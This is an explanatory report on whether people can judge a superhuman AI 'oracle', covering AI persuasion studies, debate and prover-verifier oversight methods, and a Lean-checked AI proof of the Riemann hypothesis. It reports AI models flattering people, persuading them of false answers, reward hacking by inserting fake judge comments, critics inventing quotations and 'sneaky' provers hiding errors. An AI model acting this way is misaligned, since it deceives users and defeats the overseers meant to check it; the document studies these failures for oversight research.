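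The researchers also sorted the conversations by the tactics the advisers used. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with successful persuasion. When the model flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had begun. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this association may partly reflect differences between participants. Still, training on human approval can teach a model to flatter, and this result suggests that flattery could make the model's errors harder to resist. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, although it used flattery in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

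Claiming some expertise in physics, logic or probability didn't protect people. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

In the fourth experiment, other participants played the adviser in some conversations, again with an assigned side. Everyone got feedback. The models secured agreement in 83% of all conversations and the people in 65%. Having always been right before, rather than half the time, raised a model's success rate in the fifth conversation from 55% to 90%, but a person's only from 45% to 51%. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often couldn't explain why a correct answer was correct. When defending the truth, these advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations. For example, one said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

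That clumsiness helped listeners, because a bad argument from a person was often a sign of a bad answer. In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded people of 65% of true answers but only 33% of false ones. The models' figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that argues fluently for either side gives its listeners much less evidence about which answer is true.

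### Persuasion by volume

Experts are a more demanding standard for human persuasion than ordinary participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with world-class debaters and professional fundraisers. People rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text message. Compared with a chat about something else, the models moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the fundraisers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

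In a final study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the charity's former fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of what it wrote. It replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had made things up, and false claims left them feeling just as well informed as true ones.

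The debaters who practised against the AI also had something like the grandmasters' lessons. The same coaching tool showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which may be chance. Players can learn some of the ideas that make AlphaZero strong, but much of this AI's strength lay in typing speed, which nobody can learn from examples.

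The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months. This would be some reassurance if people consulted an oracle only once, but less if they asked it questions every day or acted on its answers right away.

### Whether explanations expose wrong answers

The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade people. An ordinary explanation is supposed to help people judge an answer, and the simplest test is to show them right and wrong answers with and without explanations.

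*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a comparison. With explanations, people accepted correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%), but they didn't get better at overriding wrong advice (37.7%, against 40.0% without explanations). Their decisions improved overall, yet this can happen even when an explanation only makes people more agreeable. If a share s of the advice is correct, the change in good decisions, in percentage points, is

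4.7s − 2.3(1 − s)

This gives a gain of 3.3 points for a system that is right 80% of the time and a small loss for one that is right 30% of the time. The fall from 40.0% to 37.7% could be chance, but the formula shows why an average improvement is weak evidence that people can spot errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on AI predictions more without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

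*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for this problem. The measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts everything gets no credit for trusting a model that is usually right. It also separates answers that readers could judge unaided from those they couldn't. In a small study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each student made eight judgements in each condition, so the difference is about four judgements in total. The students could solve many of the problems themselves, so the explanations could add little.

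For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used AI models as readers. More accurate models tended to give explanations that were worse at exposing errors. Training on preferences had a similar effect in one small model. Of the wrong answers that the AI readers accepted when given no explanation, they caught 71.7% after seeing explanations from the model before this training, and 60.2% after seeing explanations from the trained model. The training probably made the bad explanations read as smoothly as the good ones. The results need confirming with people, but they suggest that a more capable oracle's errors could be harder to detect, even though it would make fewer of them.

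The one clear exception is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of correct predictions and recovered from 27.5% of wrong ones. With the model's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The model's explanations also worked better than ones written by human experts. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people can check each step of an explanation against the text without being told the correct answer. Even with the explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the wrong predictions.

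Most questions for an oracle come without the evidence, so the reader needs something to check the explanation against. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely on a model more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with AI readers. Rewording an explanation or making it sound suitably unsure didn't help, but comparing a mathematical solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem did, as did adding the results of an outside fact-check. When an oracle knows more than any fact-checker, a second opinion would have to come from another AI.

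## Experiments in which models argue or simplify so that people can judge

A second AI helps people judge the first only if it has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game meant to create that reason. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and a win for one is a loss for the other. The copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, users could read the model's answer to a question without running a debate.

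### Narrowing a dispute to one number

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. She gives 95 for the first half, which is right, and 74 for the second, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, picks the second half, and Alice has to split it the same way. After about ten steps they disagree about a single number, such as 851. Alice has to call it prime, and the judge finds that it is 23 × 37.

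A range up to a billion would take only about 30 steps. The judge can reject Alice's total without knowing the correct total and after seeing almost none of the calculation.

Debates about everyday questions can work similarly. Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might choose wrongly, so the debate should continue until one side has no reply that would change the verdict.

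### What perfect debaters could settle

Without help, a judge can settle only questions that she can work out herself. A single adviser extends this to questions whose answers come with a short check, like a completed sudoku. With a reply from an opponent, Alice's claim survives if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still accepts the claim

Each further exchange in a debate adds another "there is" and another "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that debates of reasonable length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if neither player makes a mistake.

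The result assumes that Alice always finds the best statement and Bob the best reply, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. It therefore describes what the rules of the game allow, and real models and people may fall far short of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a later theoretical paper, examines how much of a debate the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very little can be enough.

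Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a simple neural network, saw only six pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, this rose to 88.9%. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the judge was right 74.4% of the time. Neither side could lie about a pixel, so the experiment did not test false statements of fact, which are the main worry when models argue in words.

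### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could work out which half contained the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which he couldn't. Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range about which Alice is right, and she wins.

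This is an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had appeared in debate experiments without anyone designing them. The judge in the example could run the fast test herself, but no such test exists for a forecast about pensions that rests on a thousand plausible claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy, prover-estimator debate, gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his estimate is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that claim. Her reward for the round is

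d × (outcome − p)

where p is Bob's estimate and d is +1 if she called it too low and −1 if she called it too high. The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. (In the last round human judgement supplies the outcome, and before that Bob's own estimates for smaller claims do.) In the example Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance. If Alice calls one of these estimates too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages out to zero. She can't profit from the hidden flaw because she doesn't know where it is either.

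This makes life harder for an honest Alice, since Bob can attack a true argument by doubting every part of it a little. Her argument must therefore be stable. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and the same 1% doubt could sink it completely.

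An honest debater who has only a fragile argument will lose, even if both sides know the conclusion is true. The honest debater must also know whether each of her claims is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical claims and reserving their method for arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many debates, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

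### People as judges

In the first experiments with people, in 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help them answer questions about a long story. The debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) were longer, and the debaters could quote from a story that the judges couldn't read. Judges were more accurate with these debates than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models in 2024. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with single advisers when the advisers were stronger, which made the judges less accurate.

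These comparisons favour debate in two ways. First, the debaters can show the judge evidence that she lacks, and debate's advantage shrinks when she can read the story too. Second, the single adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary assistant does not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) qualifies the finding with this second condition.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In other exchanges, a single adviser defended one statement, which was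 false in half the cases, and answered questions.

| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with a group discussion still to come | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A single adviser's arguments | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The paper's main result, in the first row, is weaker than it looks. That group started well below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved. The percentages imply only 92 people, so the 57.6% and the nine-point lead over the single adviser at the end could both be luck. The second group's result is more convincing because it started near 50%, but its gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The discussion that followed produced no further gain.

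Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Judges who felt at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Debaters can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its case or adding jargon. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so jargon added at random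 would probably have less effect. However, these debaters had not been trained to win, and trained debaters might find more effective tricks.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did were less likely to believe that side. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that gap may come from differences between the stories. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. An opponent therefore seems to help most when it points the judge to something she can check.

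### Critics for weaker AI judges

Developers can't pay people to judge millions of debates, so many experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge. The results vary with the judge model. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that all five kinds of judge it tested were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, by up to 19 points. The most accurate, at 78.5%, were AI judges playing a persona that the debaters knew about.

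Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, a single adviser defended its own answer, so it was not forced to lie. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, but made no difference with the other two pairs.

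In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But an oracle's critic would usually be much better than a human judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge might be unable to check its objections.

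Rebuttals added almost nothing to the first criticism, so most of the benefit came from a second opinion rather than from competition between the models. Cooperation may work better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when two models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

### Training against a critic

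Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, which makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because training reinforces whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. In the ordinary version, the model earned more reward the more often the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to insert comments posing as the judge's own, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

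In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If the solution earned a reward r, the critic earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The more useful result is that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't see when a model starts to get worse, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

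Like the solver, the critic learned to write whatever earned reward, regardless of whether it was true. Some versions were told to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because attacks earned more reward. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because their length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the objections too short to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved this judge's verdicts, although the solver wrote in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct.

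Kenton and colleagues think that a model trained through debate will learn to trick its judge unless developers restrict the players. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, had a less encouraging result. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic won by raising spurious objections. Both teams used mathematics, where they could see what was going wrong by checking an answer key.

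### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

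The researchers then paired the first model, which they called the prover, with a verifier about a thousandth of its size. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then received one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role, it received a higher reward for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier judged correct. The next verifier trained on the new misleading solutions as well as those from earlier rounds.

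The tricks became subtle. In one problem, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. A sneaky solution from a late round gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The rest of the working follows correctly from that error.

Seventy-five people made nearly 16,000 judgements in the main test. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before training, and many more of them were correct. But the model solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In a pilot study, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. That study had only ten participants, who saw the rounds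 in order over a month and may have become tired or more practised.

The helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, so the training also made it skilled at writing false solutions. The method also needs problems with known answers, so an oracle's developers would have to hope that clear writing learned on those problems carried over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

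*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check. The solutions became easier to read without losing accuracy, though the researchers have not yet measured readability with people. The design resembles the interpreter that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom rejected in 2012. Their objection still applies wherever the interpreter would have to understand something that its readers can't check.

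### Knowledge that wins no debates

Both methods reward a model for convincing a judge, so they favour answers that are easy to defend. If a true but intricate account of a bank's weakness wins 55% of its debates and a simple false one wins 65%, training will push the model towards the false one. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who shows that a question is too hard to settle, which would at least discourage false certainty. But they admitted that nobody might notice if one debater should have said "I don't know" and the other failed to show that.

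A judge can sometimes settle a dispute about concepts she doesn't understand. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters agree on three statements from a branch of algebra: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. If one debater, Alice, then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of a functor can see from those statements that Alice is wrong, though the judge still won't know what a functor is.

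That works because the words follow strict rules. Irving and colleagues doubted that it would extend to concepts that people use but can't define, or to kinds of reasoning that people haven't discovered. Kirchner and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the example of a person who recognises a familiar face at once but can't justify the recognition to someone else in words.

Debate could also fail in the case that worried Christiano and colleagues, in which a thief steals the diamond from the SmartVault using physics that no person has discovered. Suppose both debaters know of the theft but can't teach the judge the physics in the time available. The judge still sees the diamond on the screen, so the debater who says it is gone will lose, and after enough training both will say it is safe.

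## AI proofs in mathematics that are checked but not understood

People don't have to judge an argument if a simple program can check it. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its limit in an imagined conversation. One speaker wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and the other keeps finding ways around the restrictions the first one adds, such as sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon and allowing replies of only a few bits. They end with a machine that tries to prove theorems people have chosen in advance, using the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. A separate program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys that program.

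Nobody reads the proof, so it can't mislead anyone. The sceptical speaker accepts that this might work but calls it useless. When the other speaker suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, the sceptic replies that AI safety research hardly ever depends on proving a theorem that anyone could already name. Most of the work is finding the right theorem to prove. A machine that also suggested theorems would be more useful, but it could again influence people through its suggestions.

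This machine is an extreme application of the 2012 advice to prefer questions with checkable answers. In November 2026, mathematicians received an answer much like the one the two speakers discussed, to the same question.

### What Lean checks and what people must read

The proof was written in Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). To show that the square of every even number is even, a mathematician might write that n = 2k, so n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), and the reader supplies the missing rules of arithmetic. In Lean, every step has to follow by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. People need to trust the kernel, but it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

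The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that it works. The formal statement requires the output to be in increasing order, but the company forgot to require that it also contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets the formal statement, and the kernel will accept the proof.

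Somebody therefore has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

### The proof of November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

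These zeros determine how far the count of primes differs from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula predicts about 130 more. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is below about 550, and that it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the range.

The hypothesis remained unproved until 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. No readable paper came with it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him admitting that "Claude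 far outpaced me near the finish line". Much of the final argument used mathematics in which Alpöge had little expertise, so he released a complete proof before he understood all of it.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

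The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on all four counts. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

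Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

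People had to read only a tiny part of the proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two files contain the entire claim and the other 175,185 support it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement clause by clause. The line about the zeta function came from Mathlib, but three statements about L-functions were new. In two of them, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statement false by including zeros with a real part of 0.

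A mistake that made the formal statement false would have come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. If the Riemann hypothesis were mistakenly formalized as "every zero with real part ½ has real part ½", the resulting statement would have a one-line proof that any proof assistant's kernel would accept.

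### Why the proof is hard to read

Alpöge first said he hadn't posted the paper because it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he didn't want to put out an unreadable mass of "slop". A few days later he admitted that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the corrected length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day. Alpöge expected most of those pages to turn out to be unnecessary.

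He soon turned out to be right about the Lean code. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and Rubinstein reports that it passed all his checks the next day. But the edition intended for readers has about 300,000 lines. Packing more into each line can shorten a proof, but it doesn't help a reader.

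Other AI proofs are also longer than they need to be. An author can shorten a proof by establishing a general result once and then citing it. Repeating a 50-line argument in ten places takes 500 lines, while proving it once and citing it ten times takes about 60. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that AI-written formal proofs achieve 31% of the available logical compression, compared with 73% for Mathlib. For proofs that call no automatic tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathematicians also tend to remember and reuse general results, so a proof with few of them probably teaches less.

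AI proofs can also have an unfamiliar structure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and they were more likely to diverge from the human proof when the proposition was complex.

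A proof is also harder to understand when it draws on many fields. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, sorted the steps of five large proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12, more than any of the others, and 29% of its links between steps joined different fields. Zador assigned steps to fields automatically, largely from the names of files and results, so the numbers are rough. Still, few mathematicians could be familiar with everything the proof uses.

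Yet the Riemann proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and everything in the library builds on Mathlib's definitions. By contrast, nobody could name the AlphaZero concepts, so grandmasters learned them from examples. Each step of the Riemann proof is already in human terms, but people still can't understand the proof as a whole.

### Attempts to explain it

By early December, mathematicians had an outline of the argument but no complete account that they could follow. An atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three stages. The first concerns a sum G(x) over the primes and their powers up to x, with its overall trend removed. For suitable combinations of such sums, it establishes a ceiling over long stretches of x:

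G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

where ε can be as small as anyone likes. The second stage shows that a zero with a real part above ½ would break this ceiling. A zero at 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing by roughly x^0.6. If x is 10^100 and ε is 0.001, the swing is around 10^60 but the ceiling is below 10^51. The third stage uses a known symmetry. The zeros in question come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

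The last two stages use well-understood methods. The ceiling is the hard part. It depends on chains of about √x "theta lifts", which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

The human-readable accounts are weakest at the same point. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, directed Claude and two other AI systems in writing a 265-page guide. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. He has since published a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, according to McBurnett. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has worked with Claude to produce a 73-page account that specifies the steps it assumes without proof.

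Claude has therefore helped write partial explanations, but none yet replaces the Lean code. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but predicted an "arduous" journey to "rigorous human understanding". To win the institute's million-dollar prize for the problem, a proof must be broadly accepted as well as correct.

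An AI-written guide also needs checking separately from the proof it describes. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, didn't correspond to the written proof that accompanied it. The written proof therefore didn't faithfully explain the one the computer had checked, much as Claude's account of carrying the 1 didn't describe how it had added 36 and 59. An oracle AI could pair a valid proof with a readable but wrong explanation, and people might believe both because the proof had passed its check.

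### AI results that people could follow

Some AI-assisted proofs are much easier to read. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, had a readable proof. The Navier–Stokes result had a readable but incomplete one. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, was the least digested.

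Claude's own earlier work is a closer comparison. In August 2026 someone asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it produced a lesser result about the zeros of the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called this significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a paper on the work. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the paper to understand the results and how they related to earlier work, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

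The August result extended ideas that mathematicians already had, and specialists had a paper to read from the start. In November, Claude moved further beyond what Alpöge knew, and the only finished version was the code. Both readers of the August paper worked for Anthropic, so their experience doesn't show how easily other mathematicians could follow it.

The lack of an automated checker can also force people to understand a proof. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, where verification was one of the main bottlenecks. Experts had to check the arguments, repair them and put them in context, and someone who has repaired an argument usually knows how it works. Lean can remove this bottleneck by checking proofs automatically, but experts then lose a strong reason to read them.

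However, people can read a proof for months and still miss its flaws. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, but readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

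### What mathematicians want from a proof

Three months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. After someone finds a proof, he wrote, others verify it, someone writes it up clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and it enters the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first stages far more than the last ones, so proofs pile up in between. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion".

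He also finds that AI-written mathematics often gives too much space to trivialities and too little to the new ideas. When Alpöge opened Claude's written version of the Riemann proof, for example, Theorem 1 began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

Tao thinks better writing might not be enough, because a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. If every step looks equally easy, the text is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Tao therefore proposes a test that doesn't depend on the text: authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even if it has been formally verified.

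In September, 25 Fields medallists made a related complaint in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede question whether such a result should be called a proof. They argue that proofs have traditionally justified belief by being intelligible and shareable. In principle, a reader can go through a proof alone and doesn't have to take anyone's word for it.

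Part of this independence remains in the Riemann case. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check, and dozens of people did so without having to trust Anthropic. They do rely on the checking programs and on whoever examined the formal statement, but several groups wrote or tested these separately. Rerunning the check doesn't show them why the theorem holds. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede's argument is therefore more convincing as an account of what mathematicians still lack than as a reason to doubt the result.

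*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the problem of how mathematicians as a group can be said to know something that none of them has read. Zador compares the situation to science in which people can predict results without understanding them. He thinks people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, and that a theory too large for that may work just as well.

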